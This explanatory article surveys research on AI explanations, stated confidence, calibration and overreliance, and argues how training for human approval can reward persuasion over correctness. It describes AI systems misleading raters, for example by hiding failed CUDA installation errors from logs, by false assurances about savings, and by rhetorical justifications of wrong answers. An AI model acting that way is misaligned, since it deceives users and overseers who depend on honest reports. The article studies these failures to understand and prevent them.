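# AI explanations and stated confidence as means of persuasion when they are trained for human approval

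## What explanations and confidence displays are for, and how they come to be trained

AI systems often give reasons for their answers and indicate how likely those answers are to be right. A program that classifies skin lesions may shade the part of the image that most influenced its diagnosis. A chatbot may show its working, link to web pages and add a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident". An explanation is anything shown with an answer to indicate why a reader should believe it, from highlighted words to a list of sources. Stated confidence is the number, label or wording that conveys how certain an answer is.

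Explanations and confidence displays are meant to help a doctor, a judge or an ordinary user decide whether to follow a machine's recommendation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual hope that an explanation will help that person know when to trust a recommendation and when to be sceptical, for example because the reasons make no sense. If it works, the person and the system together can be more accurate than either alone.

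The hope that explanations will help people catch errors depends on wrong answers coming with reasons that look wrong. That assumption is less safe for large language models, the text generators behind chatbots, because developers train them on which responses people prefer. The explanation a reader prefers may make an error easier or harder to spot.

### Forms of explanation and of stated confidence

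Feature highlights mark the parts of an input that counted most towards a prediction. LIME, a popular method for computing them, makes small changes to one input, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP, another method, divides the prediction among the features by a rule from cooperative game theory. Bansal and colleagues used LIME to colour words in beer and book reviews that a classifier had labelled positive or negative, and showed confidence as a percentage under the recommended label. Highlights suit that task better than tasks such as answering questions from the American law school admission test, where the logic matters more than any single word. The team found no automatic method that gave reasonable explanations for those questions, so one of them wrote short justifications by hand.

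Language models can now write justifications for their own answers. A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer is fixed. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model generates before its answer. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer. Unlike these, a link or quotation points to a source outside the system, which a reader can look up.

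*Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that stated confidence may be numerical, such as "87%", or verbal, such as "I'm not certain". The standard test is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. For example, 80% of answers marked 80% should be right. In symbols, P(right | stated confidence = c) = c for every c. Raw scores from neural networks are commonly miscalibrated. The classifier that Bansal and colleagues used was badly calibrated, so they corrected its scores before any participant saw them. They used isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from raw score to observed accuracy, on separate data.

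A confidence display can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative. That classifier was right on 84% of the study's reviews. If the screen had shown "84%" beside every review, the display would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide which answers to reject.

### Measuring the effect on readers

Experimenters sort each case by whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its answer.

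| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| AI wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. The false-acceptance rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong AI answers that people accept. Discrimination is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the false-acceptance rate, so it measures how much more often people accept right answers than wrong ones. To see why both rows of the table matter, suppose that readers judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones under each of three conditions.

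| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 40 | 50% | 20 points |
| Persuasive explanation | 75 | 55 | 65% | 20 points |
| Informative explanation | 75 | 25 | 50% | 50 points |

The persuasive explanation raises total acceptance by 15 points but doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The informative explanation doesn't change total acceptance, so a study that measured only agreement with the AI would miss its benefit.

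Accuracy can also hide the difference. When half of the AI's answers are wrong, readers of the persuasive explanation judge 60% of cases correctly, the same as readers with no explanation. When the AI is right four times in five, the same explanation raises their accuracy from 60% to 69%, because agreeing is usually the right thing to do. This matters for earlier studies that credited explanations with raising accuracy, because Bansal and colleagues found that those studies had used an AI that outperformed both the people and the human-AI teams. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%.

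Measurement has improved since, though unevenly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments chosen because they measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported overreliance and sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often people switched to its answer, but neither measure shows whether people were right to do so.

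Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, gives a more formal version of the same table. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply it to advice in *Beyond AI advice*. The hit rate H is how often people follow correct advice, and the false-alarm rate F is how often they follow incorrect advice. Discrimination ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve. The general tendency to accept or reject advice is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is negative for people who lean towards accepting. In the invented figures, the persuasive explanation raises d′ only from 0.51 to 0.55 but lowers c from 0 to −0.40. The informative explanation raises d′ to 1.35 and leaves c at 0.

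Real readers sometimes reject AI advice they should accept. Across ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, Berger and colleagues found that people who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and kept their own in 80% when it was wrong. They were weak at telling good advice from bad, and they usually stuck with their own answer. These rates cover only disagreements, but a false-acceptance rate over all wrong answers also includes cases where the person would have made the same mistake unaided. This is one reason why 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis asked people for their own judgment before showing them the advice.

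Rates with different denominators are also easy to confuse. Palod and colleagues report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which can be mistaken for the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept. Their participants, high school graduates, judged AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Those who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. Those who also saw a post-hoc argument for the answer accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. The false-acceptance rate therefore rose while "false trust" fell from 47.3% to 43.9%. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers grew from about 6 points to 16, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that such explanations raise acceptance regardless of correctness. But neither reading is secure, because each condition had only 25 people judging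 four wrong answers each, and the rise in false acceptance amounts to roughly four judgments.

Another objection is that the idea of overreliance itself judges people by hindsight. Someone who knows that an AI is right nine times in ten may sensibly follow it, even though they will sometimes be wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition fails to separate two errors: misjudging how reliable the AI is, and failing to tell its good answers from its bad ones. They compare a person's score, B, with two benchmarks: R, the score of an ideal decision-maker with the same information, and Rᵐ, the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did. R − Rᵐ is the loss from following the AI too much or too little, and Rᵐ − B is the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

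In a footnote, Guo and colleagues add that an explanation derived from the input and the recommendation would not change the ideal decision-maker's choice, since it contains no new information. Such an explanation can help only readers who lack the time or skill to work everything out themselves. By contrast, a cited document that the reader has not seen adds new information.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

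People who ask for a "good explanation" may mean one that is faithful, which reports what actually produced the answer, or one that is plausible, which makes sense to a human reader. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that had to say whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. The model chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the two options swapped places, it chose B again, which now read "implausible", and explained that midfielders do not typically take throws. Each explanation is passable on its own, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that had changed.

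Nobody can observe faithfulness directly in a large model, so researchers use proxies. For example, they cut a reasoning trace short or plant mistakes in it, then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the trace probably did little to produce the answer. These tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes their validity as an open problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

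An explanation is useful for a decision if it improves discrimination, which a faithful explanation may not do. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices in New York with help from a linear model, a weighted sum of features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some saw the weights, which are as faithful as an explanation can be, and others saw only the prediction. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. In a later experiment, the team added a note flagging the odd apartments, and the difference nearly disappeared. This fits the team's suspicion that the extra detail had distracted people from the apartment itself.

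An unfaithful explanation can still help people judge whether an answer is right. Palod and colleagues had one group of participants read arguments for and against each answer. DeepSeek R1 had produced the answers and DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments, so the arguments did not show how R1 had reached its answers. This group accepted wrong answers less often than the group given no explanation (46.9% against 54.2%) and right answers more often (67.7% against 60.4%), though again each group had only 25 people.

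Readers' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to any of this except its plausibility. Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Responses were most often favourable for the one-sided post-hoc arguments, also written by the second model (83.0%), and least often for the raw reasoning traces (56.5%), which were the only texts that had any part in producing the answers.

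### How preference training works

Developers train language models on opinions of that general kind. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the standard early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt from best to worst. Comparisons are easier to work with than marks out of ten because people's numerical scores tend to be inconsistent (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

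Next the developers train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single score r(x, y). Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices, usually under the assumption that

P(raters prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

If two responses have equal scores, raters are expected to choose either one with equal probability. If one scores a point higher, they are expected to choose it about 73% of the time. The formula has no term for truth. The reward model can learn to penalise the kinds of error that raters notice and mark down, but when raters miss an error, it learns from their mistake.

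In the last stage, the language model responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the model may drift from its starting point, because the reward is "at best a proxy objective" (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons.

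Several simpler methods have much the same effect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and instead trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls DPO a standard alternative for openly released models. Best-of-N selection draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the language model unchanged. Rejection sampling also trains the model on those highest-scoring responses. Many pipelines use another model's judgments in place of some or all of the human ones.

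All these methods compare whole responses, so the answer, its justification and any "I'm not certain" share one score. Lambert contrasts this with imitation training, which works word by word, and describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. If two responses give the same wrong answer, and a rater who cannot check it picks the one with the more fluent explanation, training makes both that explanation and the wrong answer more likely. Training likewise makes expressions of doubt more or less likely, depending on how raters respond to them.

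Raters do catch many errors. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, so preference training does not necessarily raise stated confidence.

How much training for approval affects an explanation or a confidence display depends on what the rater or reward model is given. LIME highlights and percentages computed from a classifier's scores come from separate procedures and aren't part of the text being compared, though approval can still influence them if developers choose among those procedures by what users like. A reasoning trace isn't scored directly if the reward model is given only the final response. Where a program can check the final answer, developers may reward correctness instead of approval. When a chatbot's response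 includes the words "I'm 90% sure", the reward model scores them along with the rest of the response.

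## Theory: what changes when approval becomes the target

Preference training optimises a model for raters' approval, and raters sometimes approve of wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) treats this danger as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A rater who judges ordinary answers fairly well may do worse on answers that training has shaped to please raters.

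### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that people often call simply "reward". The oracle reward, R∗, is what developers want. For a question with a definite answer, it is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. Determining it usually takes several experts working without a time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training. The human reward, Rʰᵘᵐᵃⁿ, is one person's judgment made in limited time. The training reward, Rᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ, is an automatic substitute for that person, such as a reward model fitted to people's preferences.

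A system can exploit the training reward without fooling anyone. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising program rewarded for a high ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with reference summaries. It learned to write summaries that scored well but were barely readable. This kind of failure does limited harm because people can see that the output is bad and reject it. An error that earns a high reward and also looks right to people is more dangerous because nobody rejects it.

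The hypothesis is that training on the proxy produces errors of this second kind. Optimisation raises Rᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ a good deal and R∗ little or not at all. The reward model learned from people, so it probably shares their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to rhetorical arguments. Whatever exploits the reward model may therefore exploit people too, raising Rʰᵘᵐᵃⁿ along with Rᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ. Wen and colleagues call the result "U-Sophistry", with U for "unintended", because no developer asked for it. It isn't inevitable, since the language model never receives Rʰᵘᵐᵃⁿ directly during training and a trick that works on the proxy might not work on people. In their experiment the tricks did carry over, and approval rose while correctness barely changed.

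### Approval and the quality of decisions

Suppose an AI's answers are right 60% of the time. Training can lead it to attach either a plain explanation or a rhetorical one, but the answers are the same in both cases.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 40% | 64% | 72% |
| Rhetorical | 90% | 75% | 84% | 64% |

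Approval is the share of all answers that readers accept. For the plain explanation, it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64%. A decision is correct when the reader accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. With the plain explanation, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 72% of decisions are correct. The rhetorical explanation raises approval by 20 points and lowers correct decisions by 8 points. An algorithm that rewards approval will therefore make the rhetorical explanation more common.

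Let p be the chance that an answer is right, h the share of right answers that readers accept, and f the false-acceptance rate. Then

approval = ph + (1 − p)f,

correct decisions = ph + (1 − p)(1 − f).

Both quantities rise when readers accept more right answers. When readers accept more wrong answers, approval rises and correct decisions fall.

Approval can also be written as f + p(h − f), so each extra point of accuracy adds h − f points of approval, where h − f is discrimination. Ten more points of accuracy add four points of approval with the plain explanation, but only one and a half with the rhetorical one. A flawless AI with plain explanations would get 80% approval, less than an AI that is wrong 40% of the time gets with rhetorical ones. In this example, a developer therefore gains more approval by adopting rhetoric than by improving accuracy, and after adopting it, gains less from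 further improvements in accuracy.

The natural alternative is to reward the decision that the reader ends up making. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, write this objective as

J = E[U(a, y)].

Here y is the truth about a case, a is the action the reader takes after seeing the case and the explanation, and U(a, y) is the value of that action given the truth. The expectation E averages over cases, the model's explanations and their readers. If U is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an incorrect one, J is 72% for the plain explanation and 64% for the rhetorical one, so training would favour the plain one. An approval objective would give 1 whenever the reader accepts, regardless of y.

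Shu and colleagues also distinguish their objective from rewarding a model for getting its own answers right. A reasoning trace that helps the model reach the right answer may be of little use to a person. When they trained a model on predicted human decisions, people who read its explanations made better decisions than people who read explanations from a model trained on an AI judge's preferences.

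The decision objective doesn't always favour the plain explanation, however. In the invented example, the rhetorical explanation produces more correct decisions when the AI is right more than about 78% of the time. At 90% accuracy, 83.5% of decisions are correct with the rhetorical explanation and 78% with the plain one. The choice of U can reverse this again. If U assigns a penalty of 3 to accepting a wrong answer and 1 to rejecting a right one, the plain explanation does better at 90% accuracy, with an average penalty of 0.30 compared with 0.315. Someone therefore has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and an approval score doesn't include that judgment.

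A harder problem is that developers must know the correct answer, y, to train on the decision objective. Shu and colleagues asked people whether a text came from a human or an AI, and they knew the answer because they had assembled the texts themselves. When nobody can easily settle a question, developers have no y to put into the formula, and raters are also easiest to mislead on these questions.

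### The same argument for stated confidence

Stated confidence is subject to the same pressure. Suppose raters like an answer better the more confident it sounds. A model trained on their approval then gets the most approval by claiming 100% confidence in every answer, including one that has only a 60% chance of being right.

A different reward makes 60% the best thing to say. The Brier score charges a forecaster (c − o)², where c is the stated probability and o is 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. The expected loss for an answer with chance p of being right is

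p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the forecaster says, and the second is smallest when c = p. For p = 60%, the expected loss is 0.24 if the forecaster states 60% and 0.40 if the forecaster states 100%. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting the actual probability.

A scoring rule can penalize confident errors more heavily and still be improper. Suppose raters catch every mistake, and an answer given with confidence c earns c points if it is right and loses c points if it is wrong. With a 60% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.6c − 0.4c = 0.2c, which is highest at 100% confidence. The best policy is therefore to claim certainty whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty for a wrong answer grows faster than the stated confidence.

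A proper rule also depends on using the real outcome as o. Suppose developers apply the Brier score but use the rater's verdict as o, and the stated confidence doesn't sway the rater. The model then scores best by stating the probability that the rater will accept the answer. In the earlier example, that is 64% with the plain explanation and 84% with the rhetorical one, although the answers are right 60% of the time in both cases. The model's stated confidence would match how often raters approve its answers, but would be higher than how often those answers are right.

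Payments to raters can create the same incentive. In their programming task, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75% confidence and $2 for "unsure". An incorrect verdict earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. A rater who thinks a verdict is 60% likely to be correct can therefore expect $5.80 from choosing full confidence, $3.20 from choosing 75% and $2 from choosing "unsure". The team wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn that the scheme is "not a proper scoring rule" and that nobody should read the confidence labels as true probabilities.

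### Persuading a rational reader

The analysis so far describes readers only by their acceptance rates. In economics, *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone with an interest in the outcome can often persuade even a person who reasons perfectly and knows about that interest.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and values both equally, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but he must by law report the full result. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30% of defendants if the investigation always revealed whether they were guilty.

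Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. When the result points to guilt, the judge correctly calculates a 50% chance of guilt and convicts. She convicts 60 people even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty. She gains nothing from the investigation, because she decides 70 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without any evidence.

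The general method uses v(μ), the sender's expected payoff when the receiver assigns probability μ to the defendant's guilt. Bayes's rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, requires the receiver's beliefs after the evidence to average to her belief before it. In the trial, she ends up certain of innocence 40% of the time and 50% sure of guilt the other 60%, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, her prior belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging requirement is the only restriction on the sender. His highest achievable expected payoff is the height, at her prior belief, of the lowest concave curve on or above v. In the trial, v jumps from 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5, so the curve up to that point is the line 2μ, and its height at μ = 0.3 is 0.6.

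The shape of v therefore determines how much a sender discloses. If v is convex (bends upwards), full disclosure is best for the sender. v is convex when the sender's payoff is the chance of a correct decision, because the receiver picks the likelier option and v(μ) is then the larger of μ and 1 − μ, which traces a V. This gives the decision objective a second justification, since it would reward the sender for revealing everything. If a rational rater instead gave each answer a mark equal to its probability of being right, v would be a straight line, and the choice of evidence would not affect the average mark. The prosecutor gains from choosing the evidence because the judge must convict or acquit, and small changes in her belief can tip her from one to the other.

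The same calculation limits how often a persuasive AI could get a rational reader to accept its answers. If the AI is right 60% of the time and the reader accepts an answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right, she accepts nothing without an explanation. The AI can gain the most acceptance by endorsing every right answer and 37.5% of the wrong ones, which leads her to accept 75% of all answers. She would never accept more, because at least 80% of the answers she accepts must be right. Readers of the rhetorical explanation in the earlier example accept 84% of answers, and only 64% of the accepted ones are right. Readers would accept that many only if they misjudged the evidence or set a lower standard.

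All this depends on the prosecutor being bound to an investigation that the judge understands. If he could say whatever he liked after seeing the evidence, he would declare every defendant guilty, and she would ignore him. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that, outside special cases, the sender benefits from being able to commit exactly when all of the sender's best experiments involve chance. The prosecutor's best investigation involves chance because it points to guilt for a random 3/7 of innocent defendants.

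A deployed language model is committed in one sense, because the same weights answer every user. But users do not know how often it writes a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, and must estimate this from the answers they have checked. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies a judge who similarly learns from a finite record of past cases instead of knowing the prosecutor's strategy. The judge may over- or underestimate how often the prosecutor bluffs, so the length of the record affects how much the prosecutor gains by bluffing. In this model, the judge does best with a record length that leads the prosecutor to choose the most informative signal.

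### Claims that a reader can verify

Economists reached a more hopeful result for cases where senders can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can label it "at least three apples" or leave it unlabeled, but any label must be true. If a box is labeled "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven". If the box has no label, the buyer concludes that it is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best to reveal the number.

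Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman leaves out is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. If readers treated an AI's explanations the same way, they would count a missing citation against an answer, and a model trained on their approval would learn to supply one whenever a good source existed.

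Limited attention weakens the result even when the buyer is perfectly rational. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman always presents the k most favourable. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that the remaining facts are no better than the weakest one he has seen, but he knows less than he would with full disclosure. A reader with time for only three of thirty sources is in the same position, and she will be misled if she treats the three as a fair sample.

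Several assumptions behind these results fail for the people who rate AI answers. The first is that claims are easy to check. Grossman limits his argument to claims that a buyer can verify with negligible effort or expense, such as the number of oranges in a box or the weight of a diamond. He contrasts these with a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which the doctor could explain to a patient only by teaching them something like four years of medical school. The doctor may prefer to say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is quick to say and very hard to check. A rater with a few minutes to judge a technical answer is in a position much closer to the patient's than to the orange buyer's.

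When checking takes effort, it is also less safe to assume that senders tell the truth. In Grossman's model, a seller would guarantee any true statement, and buyers would disregard a statement without a guarantee. A language model can write a false statement or cite a source that doesn't support it, and the rater will find out only by checking.

The disclosure argument also assumes a rational reader, which is doubtful. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument experimentally. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, based on mostly accurate beliefs about how receivers would act. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Raters often don't get this feedback, because they never learn whether an answer they approved was right. Wen and colleagues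 cite earlier studies finding that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or long.

Grossman has a remedy for some cases in which nobody can verify the claim itself. A car buyer can't inspect how well the car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdown. A buyer offered only a partial warranty should conclude that the seller is trying to mislead him. Scoring stated confidence against later outcomes works similarly, because an overconfident model loses reward when its answers are wrong. This scoring requires only that somebody eventually finds out whether the answer was right.

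### Raters who see only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove what can go wrong in preference training when raters see only part of what a system did. For example, a ChatGPT user may give a thumbs up to an answer without seeing the web pages the model based it on.

In this model, G is the true value of a sequence of events. The rater sees an observation of those events, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. Gᵒᵇˢ is the average of G over the sequences that the rater thinks may have produced the observation. When raters compare two observations, they choose by the usual formula for preference training, with Gᵒᵇˢ as the score. The developers want a policy, or rule of behaviour, that maximises J, the average of G, but standard RLHF and DPO both look for one that maximises Jᵒᵇˢ, the average of Gᵒᵇˢ.

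Raters can be mistaken in either direction:

overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, Gᵒᵇˢ − G),

underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, G − Gᵒᵇˢ).

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures by comparing a policy with a truly optimal one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its Jᵒᵇˢ are both higher than the optimal policy's. It looks better than the optimal policy partly because raters overrate it more. A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower than the optimal policy's. It gives raters a truer picture but does the job less well. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

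Their main theorem compares a policy that is optimal for Jᵒᵇˢ but not for J with any policy that is optimal for J but not for Jᵒᵇˢ. The first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. By definition, Jᵒᵇˢ − J equals the average overestimation error E⁺ minus the average underestimation error E⁻. The first policy has a higher Jᵒᵇˢ and a lower J than the second, so this difference is larger for it. Its average overestimation error must therefore be higher, its average underestimation error lower, or both.

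Two small examples show how each failure arises. In one, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on Nvidia's chips. It can add a command that suppresses error messages. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose, with invented values, that a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. A rater who sees a 20% chance of a hidden failure values a log that doesn't mention CUDA at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. Hiding the error therefore makes a failed installation look 3.8 points better, although it is actually 1 point worse. With these values, hiding errors lowers the rating only if the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely. In simulations of the example, the assistant switched from hiding errors to ordinary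 logging exactly where the theory predicted.

The other example involves NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. An ordinary installation prints no message when it succeeds. A detailed log would prove that it succeeded, but the rater finds logs tedious to read. If the rater is too suspicious of silence, the assistant learns to produce the detailed log every time, which is overjustification. If the rater is too trusting, the assistant learns to skip the installation. This complicates the advice to be sceptical that one might draw from Grossman and Milgrom, because disclosure takes no effort in their models and a suspicious buyer loses nothing. When explanations take time to read, suspicion may lead the assistant to add a page of unnecessary justification to a correct answer to an easy question.

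Lang and colleagues leave out systems that describe their own work in words, though they mention an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. One way to include such descriptions, and therefore explanations, in their model is to treat the text as an event that the rater sees without seeing whether its claims are true. A persuasive explanation for a wrong answer is then a case of deceptive inflation. The theorem is also about fully optimal policies learned from unlimited comparisons. It gives the direction in which training pushes a model, but experiments have to establish how far a real model goes.

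Lang and colleagues find that modelling raters' beliefs only partly corrects for what raters cannot see. Some hidden differences never affect the feedback, so no amount of feedback can reveal how much raters would care about them. For instance, a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so developers cannot learn from raters' comparisons how bad the suppression was. In four simulated cases with an artificial rater, standard training never found the truly best policy. Training that used the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck. Real raters' beliefs would also be hard to specify because they differ from person to person.

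### When approval and truth agree

Approval is a safe target if raters see everything relevant and judge it by its true value. Lang and colleagues restate an earlier proof that enough comparisons from such raters determine the true value of every sequence of events up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Occasional random mistakes do no harm, because the formula for the raters' choices already allows for them.

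A much weaker condition is enough for choosing among explanations. If the AI's accuracy is fixed and no available explanation raises the false-acceptance rate, any explanation that raises approval also raises the share of correct decisions. This holds even if raters miss 40% of errors, as long as no style of writing makes them miss more. Developers could test whether the condition holds by measuring the false-acceptance rate before and after training.

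Approval and truth also agree if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the system behaves, a case Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. Such a rater could give correct feedback without looking at any output, by working out how well the system does on average. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model also knows the prosecutor's strategy, and the prosecutor still benefits from it, but the judge must choose between two verdicts. Lang and colleagues' rater responds to the expected value of what happened, and a rational person's expectations are right on average.

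When raters fall short of that ideal, the disclosure results still offer agreement under weaker conditions, provided that claims are easy to check and readers treat missing evidence as a bad sign. Readers don't need to know how the system behaves, but they do need to know that it could have shown them any evidence it had. When claims can't be checked until later, developers can delay the reward until the outcome is known and score the decision or the stated confidence against that outcome, so that raters' approval is no longer the target.

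## Experiments with explanations that were not tuned to persuade

Rewarding a model for approval would do little harm if no explanation it could give made readers accept more wrong answers. Researchers can test whether explanations have this effect by keeping the answers the same and changing only the explanations. In most such experiments, a program computed the explanations, a researcher wrote them, or a language model produced them on request. Nobody tried several versions on readers and kept the most convincing one. The results therefore give a baseline for how explanations affect acceptance before anyone selects them for that effect.

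### People and AI of similar accuracy

Bansal and colleagues found that in earlier studies the AI was so accurate that people usually did better by deferring to it. To avoid this in their own experiments, they measured how well people did on each task, then chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate. The 1,626 participants classified beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered four-option questions from the law school admission test.

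One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others saw an explanation as well. Some explanations supported only the recommended answer, and others also covered the runner-up. In the review tasks, explanations that covered both answers highlighted words for each label in a different colour. An "adaptive" version explained the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low. The team also compared the AI's explanations with those of human experts.

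People working with the AI did better on every task than either people or the AI did alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve performance over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with little net change.

Overreliance can rise sharply while overall accuracy barely changes. The review classifier was right on 84% of cases. If an explanation raises people's accuracy by 2 percentage points on those cases and lowers it by 10.5 points on the other 16%, their overall accuracy stays the same, since 0.84 × 2 = 0.16 × 10.5.

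One possible reason for this comes from the pilot study, in which crowd workers, 50 in each of three groups, judged 50 beer reviews with help from a simple linear classifier. Highlighting words that supported the recommended label slightly raised accuracy when the classifier was right and lowered it when the classifier was wrong. The effect was weaker when the screen also highlighted words supporting the other label. The researchers suggest that someone who sees only a highlighted opening sentence may stop reading there and miss a negative ending, which a second colour would draw attention to. Even so, the one-colour group did better overall than the two-colour group, and in the main study the adaptive version didn't significantly improve accuracy.

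The pilot's highlights came directly from the classifier's weights, so they showed what had driven each prediction. People can therefore rely too much on a prediction even when its explanation is neither misleading nor fluent. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that language-model explanations also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

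### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the reward, rather than deferring to anything that looks like a reason, as these results might suggest. People can accept the answer without effort, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

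A simplified version of the argument fits in one inequality. Let V be the value of a right answer to the reader, q the reader's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, and k the cost of checking. If checking always leads to the right answer, it is worthwhile when

(1 − q)V > k.

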